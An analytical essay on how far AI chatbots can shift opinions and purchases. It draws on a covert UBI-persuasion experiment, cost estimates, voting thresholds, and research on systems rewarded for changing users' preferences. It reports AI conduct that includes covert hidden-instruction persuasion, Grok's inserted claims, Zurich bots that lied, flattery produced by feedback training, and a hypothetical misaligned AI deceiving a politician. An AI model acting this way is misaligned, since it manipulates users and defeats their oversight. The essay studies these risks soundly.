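Everyone in the book experiment used the service and had to choose a book. In a whole population, many people never open the chatbot, never raise the subject, or have forgotten the conversation by the time they vote or buy. An estimate for the population therefore has to scale down the experimental effect several times:

shift = R × E × P × L − C

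R is the share of the population that uses the service carrying the message, and E is the share of those users who encounter the message. P is the average effect on a person who encounters it, L is how much of that effect lasts until the vote or purchase, and C is how much of it rival messages undo.

Suppose 40% of voters use a chatbot and half of these users see it argue for a policy. The argument raises their support by 10 percentage points, and half of that increase lasts until election day. Support across all voters then rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.5, or 1 point. If opponents win back 0.6 points, 0.4 points remain. Halving any of the four factors would halve the 1-point shift, but most research has concentrated on only one, the initial increase in support.

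The political scientist John Zaller made a related distinction in 1992, arguing that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. R and E describe receiving, and P describes accepting. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots because earlier evaluations had measured only acceptance, among people whom researchers had paid for their attention.

The two steps are also connected. People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages, but their opinions are usually the hardest to change. An estimate that multiplies their exposure by the average person's persuadability will therefore be too high.

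### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps under conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

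For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
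- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The secret instruction allowed the chatbot to mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. All participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

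Velez and colleagues picked UBI because it should be an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, both the left and the right have supported it, and everyday worries about money create many openings to bring it up. AI companies might also want to promote it, since some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to see a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

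| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to UBI | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI | 54 words | 212 words |

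The covert effect on attitudes barely passed the test for statistical significance that the team had registered in advance, and the 1-point change in support did not pass it. The true change in support could plausibly be zero, but it could also be more than 3 points, which most campaigns would be very happy with.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. They argue that a company that wanted a large effect would have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers than covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, even users of their covert chatbot found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages.

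### Why the covert effect was so small

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Dividing the covert effect by the share of people exposed gives

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person

This assumes that the instruction did nothing to people who never saw a mention of UBI. The researchers' own figure is a little higher, at 0.068, because they counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, and some mentions of UBI were too balanced to qualify. By either figure, an exposed person moved less than a fifth as far as someone who had the overt conversation. Limited exposure therefore explains a factor of 1.7 in the roughly tenfold gap between the two treatments, and weaker persuasion of the people exposed explains a factor of about 6.

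The obvious reason covert persuasion was weaker is that a passing remark about UBI in a chat about household bills contains much less argument than a conversation devoted to UBI. Timing also matters, because people answered the survey minutes after the overt conversation but possibly weeks after the covert remark. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, and it compares people who had chosen to talk about such subjects, so it is only weak evidence that covert persuasion works better than the main result suggests but fades quickly.

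An earlier pilot on the same platform supports the same conclusion. For about a week in July, the chatbot told half of the participants about the benefits of social media for mental health whenever the subject came up, and gave the other half a balanced account. The team paid people to discuss social media, so low exposure was not a problem. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

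Repeated persuasion didn't obviously shift people's views more. The team used each person's earlier chats to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. But this compares about two such conversations with about one, so it is weak evidence about the effect of fifty.

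The experiment tested one issue and one cautious instruction, for two months, on a small platform that nobody had used before that summer. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The team changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive. On the other hand, an ordinary company doesn't pay its users to have ten conversations a week, and opinions on a more familiar issue would probably have been harder to shift. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the covert effect was so small, and so nobody knows how long either effect on UBI lasted.

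### How many conversations make one point

These results allow a rough comparison between hidden persuasion of many people and open persuasion of a few. An overt conversation raised support by 21 points, so to shift the whole electorate by 1 point, a campaign would need such a conversation with 1/21 of voters, or about 4.8%. If part of the effect fades before the election, it needs more:

| Part of the effect that lasts | Where the figure comes from | Voters needed for 1 point |
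|---|---|---|
| 100% | No fading | 4.8% |
| 57% | Attitude scale in the immigration experiment, after five weeks | 8.4% |
| 38% | Yes-or-no question in the same experiment | 12% |
| 16% | Social-media pilot, after nine weeks | about 30% |

The 57% comes from the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used a different issue and model. But the share of people who supported the policy in that experiment rose by 13 points and was only 5 points higher after five weeks, so by that measure 38% of the increase lasted. The 21 points for UBI also come from dividing people into supporters and everyone else, so 38% is the better match and 12% is the more realistic answer.

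Even that may be too low, because the chatbot in the UBI experiment always argued against the user's own opinion. A campaign for UBI would argue only in favor, and it gains no supporters by talking to people who already agree. About 60% of the participants supported UBI beforehand, so a campaign that couldn't tell who disagreed would have to talk to two and a half times as many people.

Campaigns have trouble getting close to these numbers. In the 2026 midterm elections, several campaigns sent voters text messages written by AI chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. If everyone who replied had been as persuadable as the participants in the UBI experiment, support among the targeted voters would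 have risen by 1.7% × 21, or about 0.36 points, before any of the effect faded.

Covert persuasion reaches more people because it happens inside a service they already use. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If every chatbot company had run the UBI instruction for eight weeks with the same results, opinion across all adults would have shifted by 0.5 points, with a range from −0.8 to 1.9. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 4.3% of American adults had used Anthropic's Claude in the previous week, based on the last of three survey waves with the polling firm Ipsos in spring 2026. If only Claude had been given the instruction, national opinion would therefore have shifted by about 0.04 points.

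These covert figures already include any fading during the eight weeks, so L should apply only to the time after that. They probably also overstate exposure, since they are calculated as if occasional chatbot users had been paid to use one every day or two. How much a shift of half a point matters depends on how close the decision is.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues turned the problem of exposure into a price. Their calculation divides the cost of getting a message to one person by the chance that it changes that person's mind for good:

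cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / lasting effect

A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the policy in a survey five weeks later. Nobody observed actual votes.

For the chatbot, they assumed the 5-point effect from their own experiment and tried three ways of finding people to talk to it: paying members of Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, and advertising on Meta's platforms with and without a $1 reward. The advertisements without a reward cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus 5 cents for running the AI. Dividing the total of $3.68 by 0.05 gives about $74 per persuaded voter.

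For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading voters with video ads that YouTube viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that these ads cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. People watch ads less carefully at home than in a paid experiment, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the experimental effect, or 0.05 percentage points, would remain. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

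The table scales these prices up to 100,000 voters and adds the number that each method could plausibly have delivered.

| Method | Cost per persuaded voter | Cost for 100,000 | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $48 | $4.8 million | 5,500 voters |
| Chatbot, Meta ads with a $1 reward | $53 | $5.3 million | 57,000 voters |
| Chatbot, Meta ads without a reward | $74 | $7.4 million | No separate estimate |
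| YouTube video ads | $100 | $10 million | 21,000 voters a month |

At these prices, persuading 100,000 voters would cost $4.8 to $7.4 million by chatbot and $10 million by video. But a campaign couldn't have persuaded that many at the chatbot prices. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the Meta figure holds only if the ad reaches 130 million adults and they respond as readily as the first 8,253 did. The chatbot prices also date from early 2025, and advertising usually becomes more expensive just before an election.

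Computing costs five cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded voter, so even a free model would only reduce the $74 to $73. The rest is spent on getting people's attention. A more persuasive model would reduce the cost much more. If it had the 21-point effect from the UBI experiment, and that effect faded at the same rate, the $48 would fall to about $30.

The comparison with video depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of an ad's experimental effect survives in the real world. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer because real campaigns usually achieve little and experts tend to overrate them. At the median, persuading 100,000 voters by video would cost about $700,000, or $7 each, far less than with any of the chatbots.

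They applied no discount to the chatbot, although they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, each voter would cost about $340 to $530. Someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot is surely paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's discount should probably be smaller. But the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on guesses about both discounts, and other reasonable guesses can reverse it.

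### The scarcity of attention

One reason to doubt that AI will cause a large shift is that people's attention is limited. AI can produce any amount of political material, but, as Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, people already get more than they want during an election. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 American presidential race. Another message, however well written, competes with all the others and with entertainment. People also choose their sources, and they can ignore a chatbot they consider biased, as believers in conspiracy theories ignore Wikipedia.

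Repetition doesn't necessarily solve this. Simon and Altay point to a field experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. That is far more exposure than participants in the UBI experiment had, although ads can't answer questions.

The same limit applies to better persuaders. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, described by Tadepalli, chatbots moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. This answers a question left open by the earlier British experiments, but it concerns only P. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers such results alongside the lack of visible effects outside the laboratory. His best guess is that AI's overall ability to persuade is still between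 that of an average person and an average professional. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says more bluntly that being persuasive is the easy part.

Rival campaigns can rent much the same models and then cancel part of any remaining effect, though both sides may still feel obliged to keep paying.

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Yet the Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This rules out an enormous effect but not a small one, because a one-point shift could easily go undetected within a four-point polling error. AI-generated ads are also different from conversations with AI.

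Political conversations with chatbots seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people mostly want information, though they ask for more of it as an election approaches.

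A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot mentioned the policy in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but 60% of the group encountered it. At a rate of 0.5% of conversations, someone who has 20 conversations a week will discuss an election about once every ten weeks. The relevant number for the formula is the share of users who ever encounter the message, which conversation statistics understate.

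### When people come to the chatbot

The best reply to the sceptics is that attention is scarce only for those who have to buy it, and the company behind a popular assistant already has it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The insertions were clumsy and people noticed at once, but the claims reached an audience that Grok already had. Rivals also find this kind of influence harder to cancel, because an opposing party can buy the next advertising slot on television but can't speak in a voter's private conversation with an assistant.

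*Risks from AI persuasion* adds that persuaders have always had little personal time with each listener. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, partly because they spend so long with them. An assistant or companion that someone talks to for hours every week could have a similar advantage without being unusually eloquent. This is plausible, but the UBI experiment offers little support for it so far. The covert effect was larger among participants who had trusted the chatbot from the start (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Three months with a research chatbot is also not much like a close relationship.

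The reply is much stronger for shopping than for politics. A person who asks an assistant which laptop to buy has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and is about to act, so E is close to 1 and the effect has little time to fade. If a tenth of a shop's customers asked such an assistant, and it had the 41-point effect that Salvi and colleagues measured for books, 4% of the shop's sales would move to the sponsored products. That is probably an upper limit, since people are more careful with their own money, but still several times the covert effect on UBI.

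Something similar can happen with opinions when people invite argument. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and ask others to challenge them. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's users. This shows covert AI persuasion working outside a paid experiment, on people who had already agreed to listen. However, the accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor, so we can't tell how well honest argument would have worked.

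The remaining worry is about many small nudges in the same direction. A company might favour one side slightly on dozens of topics for years, and each nudge could be too small for any experiment to detect. Whether these add up depends mainly on how much of each one lasts. If a campaign adds a points of support in every two-month period, and a share k of the accumulated shift survives from each period to the next, the total approaches

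a / (1 − k)

If a campaign shifts opinion by 1 point per period and 40% of the shift survives to the next period, the total shift levels off at about 1.7 points, however long the campaign continues. If 90% survives, it levels off at 10 points. In the UBI experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, and the effect in the social media pilot faded almost completely within nine weeks, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth for passing remarks about policy.

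It may be quite wrong for changes that people keep up themselves, such as switching to a new brand of coffee, or that spread by imitation, as diamond rings did. Then k could be close to 1, or the shift could keep growing after the campaign has ended. An eight-week experiment on separate individuals could not have detected this. Detecting it would require assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same chatbot and measuring for a year or more after the instruction was removed.

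## When changed wants change collective decisions

A shift of half a percentage point in public opinion can decide a referendum or, under stricter voting rules, change nothing. A collective instruction is what a group tells its institutions or AI systems to do. People give these instructions by voting, through the laws their representatives pass, and by buying things. They also do so by rating a chatbot's answers, because companies pool the ratings to train the next version.

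In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, 20% want a certain fizzy plum drink. Its maker runs a campaign through AI chatbots, and after two years 60% want it, a far larger shift than we would expect from any measured effect. These people buy the drink every week and vote in a referendum to subsidise it. They also tell their AI assistants to favour it and give high ratings to chatbots that recommend it.

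Nobody tampered with a ballot, and every assistant did what its user asked. Many people would still feel that something had gone wrong, though it is hard to say at which step.

### How wants become instructions

Purchases don't require a majority, so if 1% of shoppers switch to the plum drink, roughly 1% of sales move with them. But shelf space is limited, so shops eventually drop the drinks that sell slowly, and people who still prefer those drinks can no longer buy them.

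A law needs the votes of a majority of legislators, and it often passes because few people care enough to oppose it. Suppose the subsidy costs $30 million a year. The company would gain a lot, while the average adult would lose $3, which is hardly worth writing to a politician about. So the campaign might win a subsidy by making only a minority keen on the drink, if the rest don't mind.

Pooled feedback is the least visible route. Companies train reward models on which of two answers people prefer, much as Meta did with its ads. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends the plum drink to one that recommends tea, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plum answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. With a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

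new odds = old odds × e^(lead / β)

If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. A 60% majority of raters therefore produces a chatbot that recommends the plum drink 98% of the time. With 51% of raters, it would recommend the drink 60% of the time, and with 49%, 40% of the time.

The true amplification is probably smaller, because real training mixes many kinds of feedback and a chatbot can learn to recommend different drinks to different people. Still, the process works like an election with no campaign period, published result or scheduled next vote.

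### Close votes and high thresholds

In a two-way vote, each person who changes sides moves the margin by two votes. If the plum subsidy is heading for defeat by 49.7% to 50.3% and all ten million adults vote, the company needs to convert just over 30,000 opponents. The half-point shift estimated for a covert instruction in every company's chatbot would be enough.

Some votes are this close. In 2016 Colombians rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by 50.2% to 49.8%, and the result would have gone the other way if about 27,000 of the 13 million voters had switched sides. But the vote decided less than it seemed to at the time, because the government renegotiated the agreement and Congress approved the new version within two months.

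A campaign doesn't know in advance how close a vote will be. Suppose the result usually falls within a few points of what the polls suggest, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z, then

chance of passing = Φ((expected support + shift − threshold) / 3)

For a vote that needs 50%, this gives:

| Expected support | Chance with no campaign | With a 1-point shift | With a 5-point shift |
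|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 95% |
| 48% | 25% | 37% | 84% |
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 5% |

A one-point shift in support therefore changes the chance of winning a lot in an even race but hardly at all in a lopsided one. Even a very large shift can fail if the vote requires more than a simple majority. If everyone who wants the plum drink votes for the subsidy, the campaign has raised support by 40 points, to 60%. The subsidy would almost certainly pass in an ordinary referendum, but it would have only about a 1% chance if it needed two thirds of the vote.

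Many constitutions set thresholds of this kind. An amendment to the American constitution needs approval from three quarters of the states, so any 13 states can block it. The 13 smallest hold less than 5% of the population. The Swedish parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with an election in between.

A second vote also gives persuasion time to fade. Suppose the subsidy starts with 48% support and the campaign adds 3 points, giving the subsidy a 63% chance of winning the first vote. By the second vote, only one of those points is left, and its chance of winning is 37%. If the two results are independent, the chance of winning both is 23%, slightly less than the chance of winning a single vote with no campaign.

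Courts can also block such decisions, for instance if a trade treaty forbids subsidies for a single company. However, elected governments usually appoint the judges and can renegotiate the treaties. All these rules are good at stopping a brief enthusiasm but offer little protection against a want that lasts for decades, as the wish for diamond rings has.

### Where it went wrong

The campaign itself is the obvious place to look for a problem. If the company's chatbots told the truth and said whom they worked for, it is hard to object to people acquiring a taste they enjoy. But if people's own assistants praised the drink without saying that anyone had paid, users had no chance to discount the praise, and every later instruction is based on a want they might have resisted.

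The purchases look harmless, since buyers spend their own money. The vote makes tea drinkers pay for other people's pleasure, as democracies do with opera houses and football stadiums, and tea drinkers would have the same complaint if the taste had arisen by itself. A more serious problem is that the company can spend the subsidy on more persuasion, so a subsidy approved by one majority can help produce the next.

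The effect of a user's instruction to her assistant depends on its wording. She can cancel "order the plum drink on Fridays" at any time. But if she says "favour the plum drink", the assistant may leave out a report linking the drink to tooth decay, and she would then never see the information that might have changed her mind.

Pooled feedback then spreads the preference to people who never saw the campaign, or who saw it and disliked the drink. When a teenager opens a chatbot for the first time, it presents the plum drink as the normal thing to have with lunch.

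If the campaign was covert or deceptive, the first fault was the campaign itself. No later step would have caught it, because elections, shops and software that follows instructions all take people's wants as given. If the campaign was open and honest, the first fault came when an instruction made the want harder to revise, by paying for more persuasion, filtering the news or setting a default for everyone else. Some people would object even to an open and honest campaign, because they think a want is really yours only if nobody selling something put it there, but that standard would disqualify a large part of almost anyone's tastes.

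### When changing wants pays better than serving them

The drinks maker set out to change what people want, but an AI system could do so without anyone deciding it should, because of what its training rewards.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues use a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including wants, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. A system that adds up the scores people give at each moment maximises

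R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + … + R_θH(a_H)

where a is the action at each step and H is the horizon, the number of steps that training counts.

Suppose an assistant must order someone the same drink every week, either tea or a plum drink. After one week of the plum drink, with some encouragement, the person's taste changes permanently.

| Weekly rating | By the original wants | By the changed wants |
|---|---|---|
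| Tea | 6 | 2 |
| Plum drink | −2 | 10 |

Over H weeks, tea earns 6H. The plum drink loses 2 in the first week and then earns 10 a week, for a total of 10H − 12. The two plans tie at three weeks, and after that changing the person's taste earns more. Over a year it earns 508, compared with 312 for serving the taste she started with. But a year of the plum drink is worth −104 by her original wants.

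Carroll and colleagues use a darker example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it exposes him to conspiracy content, because he dislikes it, and gains 100 each later time, because he now wants more. Influencing Bob is also the better strategy once training counts more than two steps. They prove a general version for simple cases with two states of mind, where the person can't return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence is always the best strategy over a long enough horizon.

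Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people. An assistant with a shorter horizon, rewarded only for the current week, would order tea, because 6 is more than −2. But short horizons create other problems, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. A longer horizon lets training take that loss into account, which was one reason YouTube looked into using one.

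The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that this has already happened on social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms rewarded for clicks will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable", and that this may be contributing to polarisation. It is easier to choose things that a predictable person will click on. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

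The incentive is real, but it is less clear that training has led existing feeds to use this strategy. CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, describes a study by Carroll, Russell and others in which some recommender systems shifted people's preferences, but the people were simulated. Unpleasant feeds can also have a simpler cause. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study which found that the social network X wrongly counts outrage as interest. This error fills a feed with infuriating posts even if nobody's preferences have changed. To support Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that certain posts make people more predictable and that training favours those posts for this reason.

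Chatbots raise a similar problem, because people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can therefore reward flattery, an air of authority or leaving out inconvenient facts. *Risks from AI persuasion* also warns that training on simple customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their misconceptions.

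### Whose wants should count

If an assistant can change what someone wants, "do what she wants" is an incomplete instruction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to complete it. The table applies six of them to the example of the year of tea or plum drink.

| Wants that count | What the assistant should order | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | Tea (312 against −104) | Early mistakes become permanent |
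| Those she has each week | Plum drink (508 against 312) | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Plum drink (520 against 312) | The assistant can choose its own judge |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Tea, unless her taste would have changed anyway | Rules out helping her to improve on them |
| Those she would endorse with full information | Whatever she would then choose | Nobody can observe these wants |
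| All of her possible wants together | Tea, which both sets of wants rate above nothing | Often allows the assistant to do nothing at all |

People's original wants can be bad ones, even though they seem the safest choice for an AI system to follow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *Static vs Dynamic Alignment* argues that AI systems will most likely be aligned with what people wanted at the time of training, although it would be better if they followed people's present wants.

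Having an assistant serve a person's original wants doesn't even remove its incentive to change that person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to judge it by their later wants. But an assistant judged only by the final verdict can score better by influencing that verdict. In the plum example, it would change the person's taste even if training counted only a single week, because she would rate the plum drink at 10 by the end of that week.

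Relying on the wants people would endorse after full information is appealing, but nobody is ever fully informed, so somebody has to guess what those wants would be. A plum enthusiast who learned exactly how the campaign had worked on her might be annoyed or might not mind, and whoever guesses her reaction gains a good deal of power over her. The order in which she receives the information can also favour one conclusion.

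The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI system at all. This protects people well, but when a person's possible wants conflict sharply, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the only permitted action is to do nothing. Applied to a whole country, the rule would give a veto to every group that dislikes the subsidy.

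Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to the pooled preferences of a group, in which case θ would represent the public's state of mind. Some of the answers are harder to use for a whole population. For instance, if nearly everyone talks to AI systems, there is no comparison group to show what people would have wanted without them.

No formula based on the scores alone can settle the matter. If the assistant were a tutor, tea were cartoons and the plum drink were novels, the scores could be identical, yet most parents would be delighted by the change. The two cases differ in the value of the new want and in how the person came to have it.

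*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with real data on how people would allocate donated kidneys. It finds signs of several kinds of change in people's choices over time, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which the AI might ignore. An AI should respond differently to someone who has thought harder about the question than to someone who has stopped reading the details, but their answers may look much the same.

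Judging how a want changed therefore seems more promising than choosing a date on which wants count. Persuasion that is open, truthful and reversible passes this test under most theories of what is good for people. People can also have wants about their own wants. For example, a user might tell her assistant to mention new drinks but never to sell them to her. The model used by Carroll and colleagues cannot represent such a wish directly, but they think adding it would help separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do so.

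### How persuasion might redirect a society

Some writers fear that persuasion could become strong enough to change matters more important than a drink subsidy, such as who governs a country or which beliefs its people are able to question.

In 2021 *Risks from AI persuasion* proposed a demanding test for such persuasive strength. A person is told that an AI may lie to her and show her fake videos, and then talks to it for as long as she likes. The AI passes if she has an even chance of ending up trusting it more than her other sources for the next few days. A few days would be enough, because she could go back to the AI before the effect wore off.

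The post gave a 15% chance that $100 million of effort could produce such an AI at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. It gave 30% each to a companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner and to an assistant so useful that people let it filter their news. It called these figures "very made-up". It also estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions, more than 500 times as many as the largest British study used to train its reward model.

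The effects could build on each other. Movements that work hardest at spreading their beliefs and keeping their members already tend to grow, but they lose people through boredom, doubt and children who drift away. Persuasive AI could reduce those losses. Members might use it on themselves to strengthen their faith, and avoid everyone else's AI for fear of manipulation. Each movement might then become harder to argue with, even if none gained members. The extreme outcomes described in the post are isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or a lasting authoritarian government.

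*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that none of this requires superhuman eloquence. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took control of a country with human abilities. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop the ones who fail, and wait years for a crisis. It could also concentrate on a few unusually powerful people, such as the heads of AI companies, whose products reach hundreds of millions of users.

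For the drinks maker, this would mean persuading the finance minister rather than the public. The argument's weakness is that it is based on people who succeeded. Thousands of people have wanted to rule a country and failed, and backing many of them helps only if an AI can recognise a promising one early and stay undetected while the others fail.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) describes the most plausible scenario, because it depends on trust the AI has earned. A politician's AI has repeatedly been right, including about an infrastructure bill whose dismissal led to $40 million in emergency repairs. It then tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report, a remark from her chief of staff and many constituents' emails all support the claim, but each traces back to the same AI. She has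 no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the other surprising things it has told her, most of which were true.

Checking doesn't help much if the lies are rare. Suppose the finance minister's AI gives 200 recommendations in a year, and only the one about the plum subsidy is dishonest. A minister who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. The better the other 199 turn out, the less reason there seems to be to check. A minister who checks everything will be slower than rivals who don't.

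Rushing limits the claim to beliefs that are only slightly outlandish, and doesn't expect an AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. One could also call this deference to a competent adviser, with little persuasion involved. Politicians already deal with experts who exaggerate the importance of their own field, and learn to discount their advice. That habit offers some protection, but it works best against a bias that shows up repeatedly.

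### Reasons for doubt

No one in history has clearly been able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Famous leaders usually rose once, in one country, at a moment that suited them. Hypnotists depend on willing subjects, and sales staff succeed largely by approaching many people and finding the right ones. People may be unable to become as skilled at politics as at chess, because politics is noisy and gives slow feedback. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds the evolutionary argument that easy tricks that work on everybody should be rare, because our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation.

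These are good reasons to doubt that a short conversation could overturn someone's deepest commitments. They are less reassuring about an assistant that is only as persuasive as a trusted friend but talks to millions of people every day, because no human has ever been in that position.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical reason for doubt. A sender has a list of facts and wants a listener's belief in a claim E to reach some threshold p. The task is to find a selection R of the facts such that

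P(E | R) ≥ p

Thirty facts allow about a billion selections, and each additional fact doubles the number. Shortcuts can fail because one fact may change what another implies. "Shops in three cities have run out of the plum drink" suggests that the drink is popular, unless the listener also hears that the factory has flooded. Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works, but no known method quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

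The published proof has a gap, because in the cases it constructs the sender could simply report every fact. The conclusion still holds, because one can rewrite a known hard problem, finding the fewest sets that cover a list, as a persuasion problem in which each fact removes some doubts but also slightly weakens the case for E.

The result offers only weak protection, though. It concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy in others, for example when each fact is a separate measurement and the sender can leave out the unfavourable ones. A persuader also rarely needs the best selection of facts, only one that works. Listeners face the same difficulty when they look for a selection that points the other way, which helps to explain why people are persuadable even when all the information is public. Whoever has more computing power for the search gains an advantage.

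The remaining objection is that people resist persuasion. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* describes an experiment in June 2025 on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The writer opened a market on whether other users could persuade them to resolve it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to resolve it as "no". A couple of hundred traders joined in. They threatened bad ratings and offered cat pictures, and one man sent long daily messages and then turned up in person. The writer had put the chance of giving in at about 20%, but resolved the market as "yes" after a month and about $4,000 in donations to charity.

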